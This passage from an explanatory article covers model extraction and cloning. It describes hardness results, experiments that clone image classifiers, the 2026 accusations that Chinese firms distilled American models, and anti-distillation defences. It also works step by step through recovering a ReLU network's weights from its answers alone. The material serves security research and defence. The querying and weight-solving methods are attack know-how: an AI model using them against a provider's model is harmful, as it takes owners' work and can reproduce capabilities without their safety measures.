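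Hyperparameters fall outside the definition, because the trained model runs without them. Zhao and colleagues still include an attack by Wang and Gong that recovers the regularization coefficient λ. When training finishes, the pull of the data on each weight balances the pull of the penalty on large weights:

slope of the loss + λ × slope of the penalty = 0

If the slopes at the final weight are −0.4 and 4, then λ must be 0.1. The attacker can only calculate these slopes after obtaining the weights.

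### Can you check that a copy matches?

Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether an extracted copy is functionally equivalent to the victim is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights. A fast method that always worked would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that no one knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

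The proof encodes a puzzle called subset sum in a network: given a list of numbers, decide whether some of them add up to a target. With 3, 5, 9 and 14, you can make 19 by adding 5 and 14, but you can't make 18. With four numbers you can try all 16 selections, but with 100 long numbers there are about 10³⁰.

Now build two networks. One outputs 0 whatever the input. The other has an on/off input for each number, adds up the numbers whose inputs are on to get a sum s, and computes

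ReLU(s − T + ½) + ReLU(s − T − ½) − 2·ReLU(s − T)

where T is the target. If s equals T, this comes to ½. For any other whole number it comes to 0. So the two networks differ only if some selection hits the target, and anyone who could always tell whether they differ could solve the puzzle.

Vassilev and colleagues summarise the result differently, writing that Jagielski's team showed that extracting functionally equivalent models is NP-hard. The theorem is about checking whether two networks with known weights are functionally equivalent, whereas extraction means finding unknown weights.

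The claim about extraction still follows, with a little more work. Suppose a fast method correctly extracts every network from its answers. If none of its queries to the second network hits the target, it gets only zeros, just as it would from the first network. It would then return the same copy for both and be wrong about one of them. A method that is never wrong must therefore find a selection that hits the target whenever one exists, which solves the puzzle.

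Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some networks can take a huge number of queries to extract, however much computing power the attacker has. Their example is a two-layer network with 3k neurons that outputs 0 everywhere except inside one tiny box of inputs. If each input can take p values, finding the box can take about pᵏ queries. For 8-bit pixels and k = 10, which means 30 neurons, that is about 10²⁴ queries, or some 460 trillion years at 5,000 queries a minute.

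These are all worst-case results, so they rule out only a method that works quickly on every network, including those designed to be difficult to extract. Engineers don't usually train networks like that, although a tamperer who plants a hidden response to a rare trigger creates something similar. Carlini and colleagues recovered the 784-128-1 network in under an hour, so "NP-hard" in the NIST catalogue doesn't mean that extraction is always impractical.

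### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks take confidential information from an AI system without recovering its weights. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, distinguish model extraction from the rest by whether the attacker wants information about the model or about its training data.

A thief who steals the weight file gets a perfect copy of the model without inferring anything. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this kind of theft separately from extraction in its entry *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, which notes that either one gives the thief unlimited use of the model without paying.

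*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines training-data extraction as getting a model to reproduce text or images from its training set exactly or almost exactly. The attacker gets some training examples but not the model's parameters.

Despite its name, model inversion recovers information about the training data, not the model. It works back from the model's outputs to infer, for example, what a person in a face-recognition dataset looks like. Vassilev and colleagues say the results resemble the training images but are not the originals.

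System-prompt extraction reveals the hidden instructions that an application places before a user's message. These instructions are part of the model's input, and the owner can rewrite them without changing the model's weights.

A defense against one of these attacks may do nothing to stop another. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the result, protects against reconstruction of training data. But Vassilev and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model.

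### Wider uses of the word

Many security documents use "extraction" to mean cloning, including MITRE's ATLAS entry *Extract AI Model*. A broader ATLAS entry, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, groups cloning with model inversion and with membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, defines extraction more loosely still. One item in its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers model extraction through an API, which produces a partial replica or a "shadow model". Another covers fine-tuning a different model on the victim's outputs, which it says creates "a functional equivalent". By Jagielski's definition, a functional equivalent would give identical answers to every possible prompt, which fine-tuning won't achieve. A third item, on side channels, covers harvesting weights. OWASP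 lists system prompts under a separate risk, which the 2026 edition calls "Hidden context exposure", according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model extraction" most broadly. It includes the theft of training data and prompts, on the grounds that recovering training data takes sensitive information directly out of the model. That's a reasonable way to organise a survey of what can leak from a chatbot, but it fits badly with the paper's own formal definition, in which the attacker trains a surrogate that replicates the victim's behaviour. Stealing a prompt involves no surrogate, and the paper's category of parameter recovery doesn't fit the definition either.

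The definition of extraction affects which defences look effective. In 2020, Jagielski's and Carlini's teams both said that their methods for recovering weights would fail if the provider returned only the top label. But an attacker can train a clone on labels alone, so this defence would do little to stop the attack that MITRE calls extraction.

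## Does training a copy on a model's answers extract it?

Training a copy on a model's answers produces a model that behaves much like the original but has different weights. By the cryptographers' standard this is not extraction, because the copier learns none of the owner's parameters. But security catalogues list it as extraction, and in 2026 American AI companies and three US agencies used the word when they accused Chinese firms of copying American models.

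### Copying by example

The copier first collects unlabeled inputs of the kind they care about, such as photographs or emails. They send these to the victim model and record its answers. Then they train their own network to give the same answers, using them in place of labels from human workers.

Training needs a number that measures how far off the copy still is. If the victim returns probabilities p and the copy returns q, the usual choice is the cross-entropy:

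loss = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … + pₙ log qₙ)

In the sentence about the cat, the victim gave "mat", "sofa" and "roof" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the copy currently gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.90 with natural logarithms. Training adjusts the copy's weights to reduce the loss. The loss can't fall below 0.83, its value when the copy's probabilities equal the victim's.

The victim's probabilities give the copier more information than a label alone, because they also show that "sofa" was a fair second choice and "roof" a poor third. Copiers often soften the probabilities first by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. With T = 1.5, the three probabilities become 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15, so the runners-up count for more in the loss. If the victim returns only the top label, the method still works, but the copy learns less from each query.

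With language models, the inputs are prompts and the answers are text. Copiers choose the prompts, so they can target a particular skill, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out. They can also have the victim model grade the copy's attempts, then train the copy to score higher.

### The ImageNet experiment

Jagielski and colleagues tried cloning on a large image classifier with 193 million parameters, which its makers had trained on a billion Instagram images. On ImageNet, a public test with 1,000 classes of photograph, the original classifier's first choice was right 84.2% of the time, and the right class was among its top five choices 97.2% of the time.

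The team simulated a thief who has the 1.3 million public ImageNet training photographs but not the billion private images. They ignored the photographs' labels, queried the victim model on either a tenth or all of the photographs, and trained new networks on its answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the public labels without querying the victim.

The table gives results for ResNet-v2-200, the larger of the two networks they trained. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the copy's top five choices include the right class, and fidelity is the share for which they include the victim's answer.

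| Share of photographs labelled | Source of the labels | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Public labels | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| 10% | Victim, all probabilities | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| 10% | Victim, top five probabilities | 85.00% | 86.67% |
| 100% | Public labels | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| 100% | Victim, all probabilities | 94.26% | 96.24% |
| 100% | Victim, top five probabilities | 94.21% | 95.85% |

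Training on the victim's answers helped slightly in every comparison. With all the photographs, it raised accuracy by 0.56 points and fidelity by 1.13 points. The network trained without the victim's answers already agreed with the victim on 95.11% of the test images. Two competent models usually agree because they have learned to recognise the same things, so high agreement is weak evidence that one copied the other.

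Hiding all but the top five probabilities made almost no difference to the copying. No copy matched the victim's top-five accuracy of 97.2%. The best copy trained on the victim's labels for a tenth of the photographs had a top-one accuracy of 64.5%, against the victim's 84.2%. It also learned from the other 90% of the photographs, which the victim had not labelled, by predicting which way up each one was. The same method with public labels scored 62.5%. Jagielski and colleagues count the attack as a success because the copy is a better classifier than the attacker could have trained with the public labels, which is a modest standard.

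Copies came much closer to the victim's accuracy on easier tasks. On photographs of house numbers, the victim was right 97.36% of the time. A copy trained using its answers to 250 queries reached 95.82%, and 4,000 queries raised that to 97.07%. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, the victim scored 95.75% and the copy scored 93.29% after 4,000 queries. These copies used MixMatch, which guesses labels for the images the victim hasn't labelled and trains on those guesses too. The tests generously assumed that the copier had all of the victim's training images, without the labels.

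### Identical training, different copies

Jagielski and colleagues tested how close cloning can get under conditions that favored the copier. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, and trained copies on the victim's own data. In one version, the copies also had the same starting weights as the victim and saw the pictures in the same order. They trained ten copies in each version and measured how often the models agreed.

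| Inputs | Same starting weights and order | Both different |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

The copies still differed in the first version because graphics chips introduce some randomness. A chip adds up long lists of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run, and because of rounding, the total can depend on the order. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps.

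The team's conclusion that even a copier with the victim's exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity is too strong as a general claim. The copier can ask about more pictures than the victim trained on, and more answers would probably raise the agreement on ordinary clothing. The result for random pixels is harder to overcome this way, because any copier can ask about only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures, and the copy has to guess about the rest.

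Das and colleagues proved that, for random deep networks with on/off inputs and a yes-or-no output, the number of samples any "statistical query" method needs grows exponentially with the network's depth. A random network's weights are set by chance, not by training. A statistical query method learns only from noisy averages over many examples. Ordinary training by gradient descent is close to that, since each step follows the average error on a batch.

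Roughly, each extra layer further scrambles the relation between input and output, which shrinks the average signal a learner could follow. If each layer halves the signal, about a millionth is left after 20 layers. The noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so the learner would need about a trillion samples. Trained networks are usually much more orderly than random ones, so the theorem doesn't rule out good clones of real models. It also doesn't cover methods that study the exact answers at a few carefully chosen points.

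### Why the weights come out different

A copy can match a model's answers without recovering the model. For example, suppose a copier queries the one-neuron network from the previous section, 3·ReLU(2x − 4), at x = 3, 4 and 5 and gets 6, 12 and 18. The straight line 6x − 12 fits all three answers exactly, so training could stop there with zero loss. The copy would then have no ReLU and different weights, and at x = 0 it would give −12 where the victim gives 0. Training would not correct this error because the training data included no inputs where the two differ.

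A large network can match the same recorded answers with many different sets of weights, and chance determines which set a training run produces. The copy's architecture can also differ from the victim's. One of the ImageNet copies, ResNet-v2-50, has about 26 million parameters, while the victim has 193 million, so most of the victim's weights have no counterpart in the copy.

People who clone a language model usually start from a model already trained on a huge amount of text. Its weights are unrelated to the victim's, and training on the victim's answers adjusts them only until the copy's replies look similar. Even if the copy imitated the victim perfectly, its maker would learn almost nothing about the victim's individual weights.

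### The accusations of 2026

In a letter sent to a US House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model, of using distillation to "free-ride" on the work of American companies (Taipei Times, 2026). According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also wrote that Chinese firms had shifted from collecting models' written-out reasoning to longer processes that generate synthetic data, clean it and train on preferences between answers.

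On 23 February 2026, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese firms had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said that coding and the use of software tools were among the main targets. It also claimed that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

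Google's threat-intelligence team published a similar account. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood (2026) lists Google, Anthropic and xAI among the accusers and describes R1 as the first highly publicised case. He notes that DeepSeek wrote in a paper about using external data to improve R1. External data can come from many places, so this isn't an admission of cloning.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned of industrial-scale distillation in a memo described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He said the resulting products could appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen team had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*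 (Constantin, 2026). By September the company put the figure at more than 151 million between May and July, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together.

Exame also relays Anthropic's allegation, from the same report, that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Serving another model's answers isn't cloning, but a firm that keeps them could train on them later.

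The US government backed the accusations on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the firms had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data the firm allegedly obtained by distillation.

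Some details in the agencies' account conflict. They say DeepSeek drew on a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek could have trained a later version of V3 on GPT-5's answers, but not the original R1.

In July, Moonshot denied that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. At the end of September, OpenAI attributed the core of a July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. The campaign had tried to get at the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". China has rejected the American claims and promised "countermeasures"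 if Washington uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

According to Computer Weekly, authors and publishers say the American companies alleging distillation took work without permission to train their own models. This weakens any appeal to the principle that nobody may train on other people's work without asking, but it doesn't show that the distillation claims are false.

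The newest allegation is the least certain. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes an anonymously sourced report that the two firms relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Neither firm had confirmed the claim, and nobody had published server logs, account records or training data that would let an outsider check it. The article adds that similar outputs don't prove copying, which fits the ImageNet results.

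There is better evidence that Chinese firms used Claude heavily than of how much their models gained from it. Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These claims are specific about who was using Claude, but they come from a competitor. They don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without Claude's answers, and nobody outside the firms can say.

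### Three uses of one word

Machine learning researchers tend to call cloning a kind of extraction. Jagielski and colleagues list cloning and weight recovery as extraction attacks with different goals, and the surveys and security catalogues in the previous section do much the same. This grouping is useful for defending an API, because both attacks start with an outsider sending queries.

Cryptanalysts count a model as extracted only if its parameters are recovered, and Carlini's team requires at least some of the model's actual weights. By that standard, 151 million exchanges with Claude would have extracted nothing. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* (2026) says of the June accusation that Alibaba did not obtain Claude's source code, weights or training data.

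The US agencies refer to extracting "proprietary functionalities and capabilities". An October Anthropic post, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, similarly defines distillation attacks as campaigns to extract one model's capabilities and "replicate them in another". The agencies' wording identifies the copier's goal, a model that can do what the owner paid to make possible. But a capability isn't a secret in the way a weight is, because a weight has a true value that the attacker either has or doesn't have. Many models can write software, and a developer can improve its model's coding without using Claude, so it's hard to say which part of a rival's skill is "proprietary".

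It seems better to use "extraction" only for recovering a model's parameters or architecture, and to call training a copy on its answers "cloning". If a company announces an extraction attack without saying which kind it means, its customers can't tell whether someone now has the model itself.

The harm from stealing a model's weights and the harm from cloning it through its answers differ partly in degree. A thief with Claude's weights could run Claude itself, with all its abilities, from the first day. Someone who clones it gets a better version of their own model and still has to pay for that model and the training. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and uses this to argue for restricting chip exports.

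The safety concern applies to both. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that copiers can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* adds that training on harmless-looking answers can also be risky, because a copy that learns from ordinary coding help may pick up skills that are useful to an attacker. The Tribune reports that Anthropic cites Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. US government evaluators judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date, and Anthropic alleges that Z.AI extracted cyber capabilities from American models to build it. The allegation doesn't establish how dangerous the model would have been otherwise.

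The choice of word matters more in law, because trade-secret law protects what the owner keeps secret, and an owner doesn't keep an answer secret from the customer who receives it. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified to the Senate in April, describes the firms' conduct as a contractual violation of the providers' terms of service. International Business Times UK likewise says the allegations mainly concern service agreements and that no court has established them. OpenAI's agreement generally forbids customers to use outputs to develop competing models. A provider might have a better trade-secret argument about reasoning that it deliberately hides. But hidden reasoning is still text that the model produced, and obtaining it doesn't give anyone more of the weights.

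### Cloning a model that anyone can download

Distillation is also an ordinary way to build models with the consent of the original model's owner. Anthropic says leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight ones. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), a paper on a defence against unwanted copying, notes that OpenAI sells distillation as a service in its API.

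Anyone can also train a copy on an open-weight model's answers. They can download the weights, run the model on their own computers as often as they like, and record every logit and intermediate value along with the answers. They learn nothing confidential, because the owner has published the model. The copy's weights still differ from the original's, but the copier already has the original weights. If the licence restricts such use, the owner can still object to the breach.

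The agencies' advisory blurs this line by including GPT-oss-20b in its list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. OpenAI published that model in 2025 under a permissive licence for anyone to download, so Moonshot could learn from it without taking anything from OpenAI, whatever it did with the closed models on the list. American firms also learn from Chinese open models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

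### Making a model harder to clone

The cheapest defence is a clause in the terms of use. It gives the owner grounds to close an account or sue, but the owner must first identify who was behind the account, and suing a firm in another country is slow. The providers say their terms already forbade all the campaigns described above.

Owners also watch for suspicious queries. Anthropic says a single request to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* lists warning signs that OpenAI looks for, such as users who score the model's responses or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds others from the September advisory, including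 accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately. Legitimate businesses can show the same signs, especially if they run automated software.

Anthropic reported on 12 October that its new safeguards had cut the reasoning that distillers extract from Claude by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* says the company also claimed that they wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate applies to single requests, the safeguards could still mistakenly block nearly 10,000 of every ten million legitimate ones. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the figures come from the company's own evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, including those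 of legitimate customers.

The figure for extraction also includes only the distillers a company has noticed. A campaign that looked like ordinary use would not appear in the numbers before or after. Some of the copying may have moved elsewhere. The sources behind the GPT-6 Astra allegation said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese firms towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser.

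Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Copiers value this reasoning because it shows how to reach the answer, so providers hide it or show only a summary. OpenAI tested how often automated attackers could recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request. It reported that they succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against the better-guarded GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that success fell from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning in the current request. These are the company's own tests, and people with time and a strong motive may find methods that its automated attackers missed.

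OpenAI's own study gives mixed evidence on whether hiding a model's reasoning prevents a good clone. The company trained two versions of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it did better only with the most computing power tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. The results also suggest that a copier can train a fairly capable clone on the answers every customer receives.

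The September advisory also recommends that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. Help Net Security mentions varying the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning, and quietly moving suspects to a weaker model. *Antidistillation Sampling* proposes changing how the model picks its next token so that its reasoning is less useful for training a copy but still leads to good answers.

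If the provider wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer pays for worse answers and can't find out. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic at first hid the anti-distillation safeguards in its Fable 5 model and made them visible after developers protested.

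## How can answers alone reveal a network's weights?

An extractor has to calculate a model's weights, because a clone trained until its answers look right ends up with different ones. Each scored answer is an equation with the weights as unknowns, so with enough answers the extractor can try to solve for them. This is easiest for a linear model, such as the spam filter in the earlier sections, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a limit.

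### Solving a linear model

Lowd and Meek (2005) showed in *Adversarial Learning* that an attacker can find a linear model's weights, up to a common scale, from its verdicts alone. They imagined a spammer who wants the weights only to get a message past a filter with as few changes as possible. The spammer starts with one message the filter blocks and one it lets through, then changes the blocked message into the other, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.

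Suppose the filter multiplies its points (2 for "prize", 1.5 for "transfer" and −1 for "invoice") by how often each word appears per hundred words, and blocks any message that scores above 3. The spammer finds that "prize" matters and calls its weight 1. By repeatedly halving the range, they find that the verdict flips when "prize" reaches 1.5, so the limit is 1.5 on this scale. They then set "prize" to 0.5, one unit below the limit, and raise "transfer" until the filter blocks the message, at about 1.33. The weight of "transfer" is therefore 1/1.33, or 0.75. For "invoice", they set "prize" to 2.5, one unit above the limit, and find that the message gets through once "invoice" reaches 2, which gives a weight of −0.5. The recovered weights and limit are all half the original values, so the recovered filter makes the same decisions. Each extra query halves the remaining error, so high precision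 takes few queries.

Many real filters only check whether a word is present, so a spammer can't vary a feature gradually. For yes-or-no features, Lowd and Meek proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a given feature can ever change the filter's decision. Their method for this case looks for a way to disguise spam with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without recovering the weights. They tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of the 1,000 most common English words, the simulated spammer needed a median of 10,000 queries for one filter and 25,000 for the other. These medians exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a word that affected the filter's decision (16% for one filter and 28% for the other).

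Extraction becomes much easier if the service returns a score. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked logistic regression, a linear model that turns its weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

Here x is the list of d inputs, w is the list of their weights, and β is the bias. The formula can be run backwards:

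ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The left side is a number that the extractor can calculate from the answer, and the right side is a plain weighted sum. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, provided that none of the inputs is redundant. If the spam filter returned such a probability, with a bias of −3 in place of the limit, four messages would reveal everything:

| Message contains | Probability of spam | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
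|---|---|---|
| None of the words | 0.0474 | −3 |
| "prize" | 0.2689 | −1 |
| "transfer" | 0.1824 | −1.5 |
| "invoice" | 0.0180 | −4 |

The first row gives the bias, and subtracting it from the others gives 2, 1.5 and −1. This works even though the features are yes-or-no.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions that they had trained on several public data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. They also extracted models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's machine learning service. One took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. The number of queries depends only on the number of unknowns, not on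 how much data the model was trained on.

Equation solving doesn't work on decision trees, because a tree's score stays constant until the input crosses into another branch. To extract trees, the team used the scores to recognise which branch an input had reached, then changed one feature at a time to find where the branches divide.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried a small neural network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns. The equations are no longer linear, so they searched for weights that fit the answers by gradient descent, as in ordinary training. With 11,125 queries, the copy gave the same label as the victim on 99.96% of test inputs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, puts the number of queries needed for equation solving at one to four per parameter, depending on the type of model. But Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent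 can settle on weights that fit the answers well and still differ from the victim's. Their attack on a neural network is therefore closer to cloning the model than to solving for its weights.

### A network with one hidden layer

A ReLU network behaves like a linear model on each of its flat facets. An extractor can measure the slope of a facet by nudging one input at a time by a small amount ε:

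slope ≈ (f(x + ε) − f(x)) / ε

These slopes don't directly give the weights, because each one adds up contributions from every active neuron. To isolate one neuron, the extractor compares the facets on either side of a crease. Crossing the crease switches that neuron on or off and leaves the others as they were. Subtracting one facet's slopes from the other's therefore leaves only that neuron's contribution, which is its incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. An input on the crease, where the neuron's sum is exactly zero, is called a critical point.

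Milli, Schmidt and colleagues proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) that an extractor can learn a network with one hidden layer this way if the service returns the slopes. Some services do, to show customers which inputs mattered most to a decision. One such answer reveals all the weights of a linear model. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, extracting a network with h hidden neurons takes on the order of h·log h slope queries. Most services don't return slopes, so Jagielski and colleagues used ordinary queries on slightly changed inputs instead.

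### A worked example

Suppose the victim model is

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4)

The extractor knows that it has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output, but none of the numbers.

They start by looking for critical points along a line, keeping x₂ at 0 and varying x₁ from 0 to 6. Near x₁ = 0 the answers are all 0, so the slope is 0. At the other end, f(5.9, 0) = 31.5 and f(6, 0) = 32, so the slope is 5. The slopes differ, so there is at least one crease in between. A single crease would be where the lines y = 0 and y = 5x₁ + 2 meet, but they meet at x₁ = −0.4, which is outside the range, so there must be more than one.

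The extractor splits the range in half and tries again. Between 0 and 3, the lines are y = 0 and y = 6x₁ − 2, which meet at x₁ = 1/3, where both equal 0. The model also returns 0 there, so the extractor accepts 1/3 as a critical point. Between 3 and 6, the lines are y = 6x₁ − 2 and y = 5x₁ + 2, which meet at x₁ = 4, where both equal 22. The model also returns 22 there.

Each of these tests takes five queries, two at each end to get the slope and one to check the prediction. A search that kept halving the range would need about 20 queries to locate a crease to 20 binary digits.

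Next the extractor measures the slopes in both directions at one point on each facet:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Slope along x₁ | Slope along x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 6 | −2 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | −4 |

The slopes jump by (6, −2) at x₁ = 1/3 and by (−1, −2) at x₁ = 4. The neuron that causes the first jump therefore has a weight on x₂ that is −1/3 of its weight on x₁. A neuron's scale is arbitrary, so the extractor sets the weight on x₁ to 1 and gets weights of (1, −1/3). The neuron's sum must be 0 at the critical point (1/3, 0), so its bias is −1/3. The same steps give the other neuron weights of (1, 2) and a bias of −4.

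The signs are still unknown. The first neuron's sum could be x₁ − x₂/3 − 1/3 or its negative, because a neuron that switches on at a crease can cause the same jump as one that switches off there. The two neurons' outputs differ by the sum itself, since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, and that sum has no crease.

To check the signs it guessed, the extractor finds the input at which both sums are zero, (6/7, 11/7), where the model returns 0. Moving from there by (2, −1) changes the first neuron's sum and leaves the second's at zero. The model returns 14 after a step of (2, −1) and 0 after a step of (−2, 1), so the first neuron is active where x₁ − x₂/3 − 1/3 is positive, as guessed. If the answers had been the other way round, the extractor would have flipped the signs of the weights and the bias. Steps of (1, 3) and (−1, −3) test the second neuron alone. The model returns −7 and 0, so that guess was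 right too.

Only the outgoing weights a and b and the output's bias c remain:

f = a·ReLU(x₁ − x₂/3 − 1/3) + b·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4) + c

The extractor can calculate both ReLU terms for any input, so this is a linear model and the earlier algebra works. The answer at (0, 0) is 0, so c = 0. The answer at (1, 0) is 4, so 2a/3 = 4 and a = 6. The answer at (5, 0) is 27, so 28 + b = 27 and b = −1. A real attack has more answers than unknowns, and the answers contain small rounding errors, so the extractor uses least squares, which picks the values that give the smallest total squared error.

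The copy is

6·ReLU(x₁ − x₂/3 − 1/3) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4)

Multiplying the first neuron's sum by 3 and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 turns this formula into the victim's. The two formulas give the same output for every input, including those the extractor never tried.

### From two neurons to 128

Jagielski's team ran this procedure on real networks with a shortcut. They stepped a little way forward and back from the critical point along each input and recorded how much the slope changed, instead of measuring the slopes at separate points on each facet. This loses the minus signs. For the first neuron in the example, it gives 6 and 2 instead of 6 and −2. To get the signs back, they also stepped along the diagonal, changing both inputs at once. That gives 4, which is 6 − 2, so the two weights must have opposite signs. Weights with the same sign would give 8.

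One random line is usually enough to find every neuron in the layer. Along the line, a neuron's sum rises or falls steadily, so it passes through zero once unless the line runs parallel to the crease. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of weights. Jagielski and colleagues point out that no method that uses ordinary answers can reduce that number by more than a constant factor.

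They trained networks with between 12,500 and 100,000 parameters on MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits. The attack took about 150,000 queries for the smallest network and 1.2 million for the largest, or roughly twelve per parameter. Each copy of the smaller networks gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. Copies of the largest networks differed from the originals on two images on average. The recovered first-layer weights were accurate to 23 bits on average, or about one part in eight million.

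The attack worked equally well on networks trained to recognise colour photographs, even though those networks were right only 29% to 46% of the time. Because the attack calculates the weights, it doesn't depend on how accurate the network is.

The remaining errors came from the roughly one in 10,000 slope measurements that went wrong, each of which spoiled one weight. The extractor works out a neuron's bias from its weights, so a wrong weight also made the bias wrong, which affected the neuron's sum for every input. The team mostly fixed this by keeping the recovered weights and training a small correction to each bias along with the last layer. The worst copy, which had 128 neurons, agreed with its victim 80% of the time before the repair and 99.75% after. The paper doesn't explain how such a bad copy fits with its 99.98% average for networks of that size, so that copy may come from a different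 set of runs.

### Breaking a network like a cipher

Carlini and colleagues extended the attack to deeper networks, guided by their comparison of models with block ciphers, which encrypt a message in fixed-size chunks. The weights correspond to the key, and querying a model freely corresponds to a chosen-plaintext attack.

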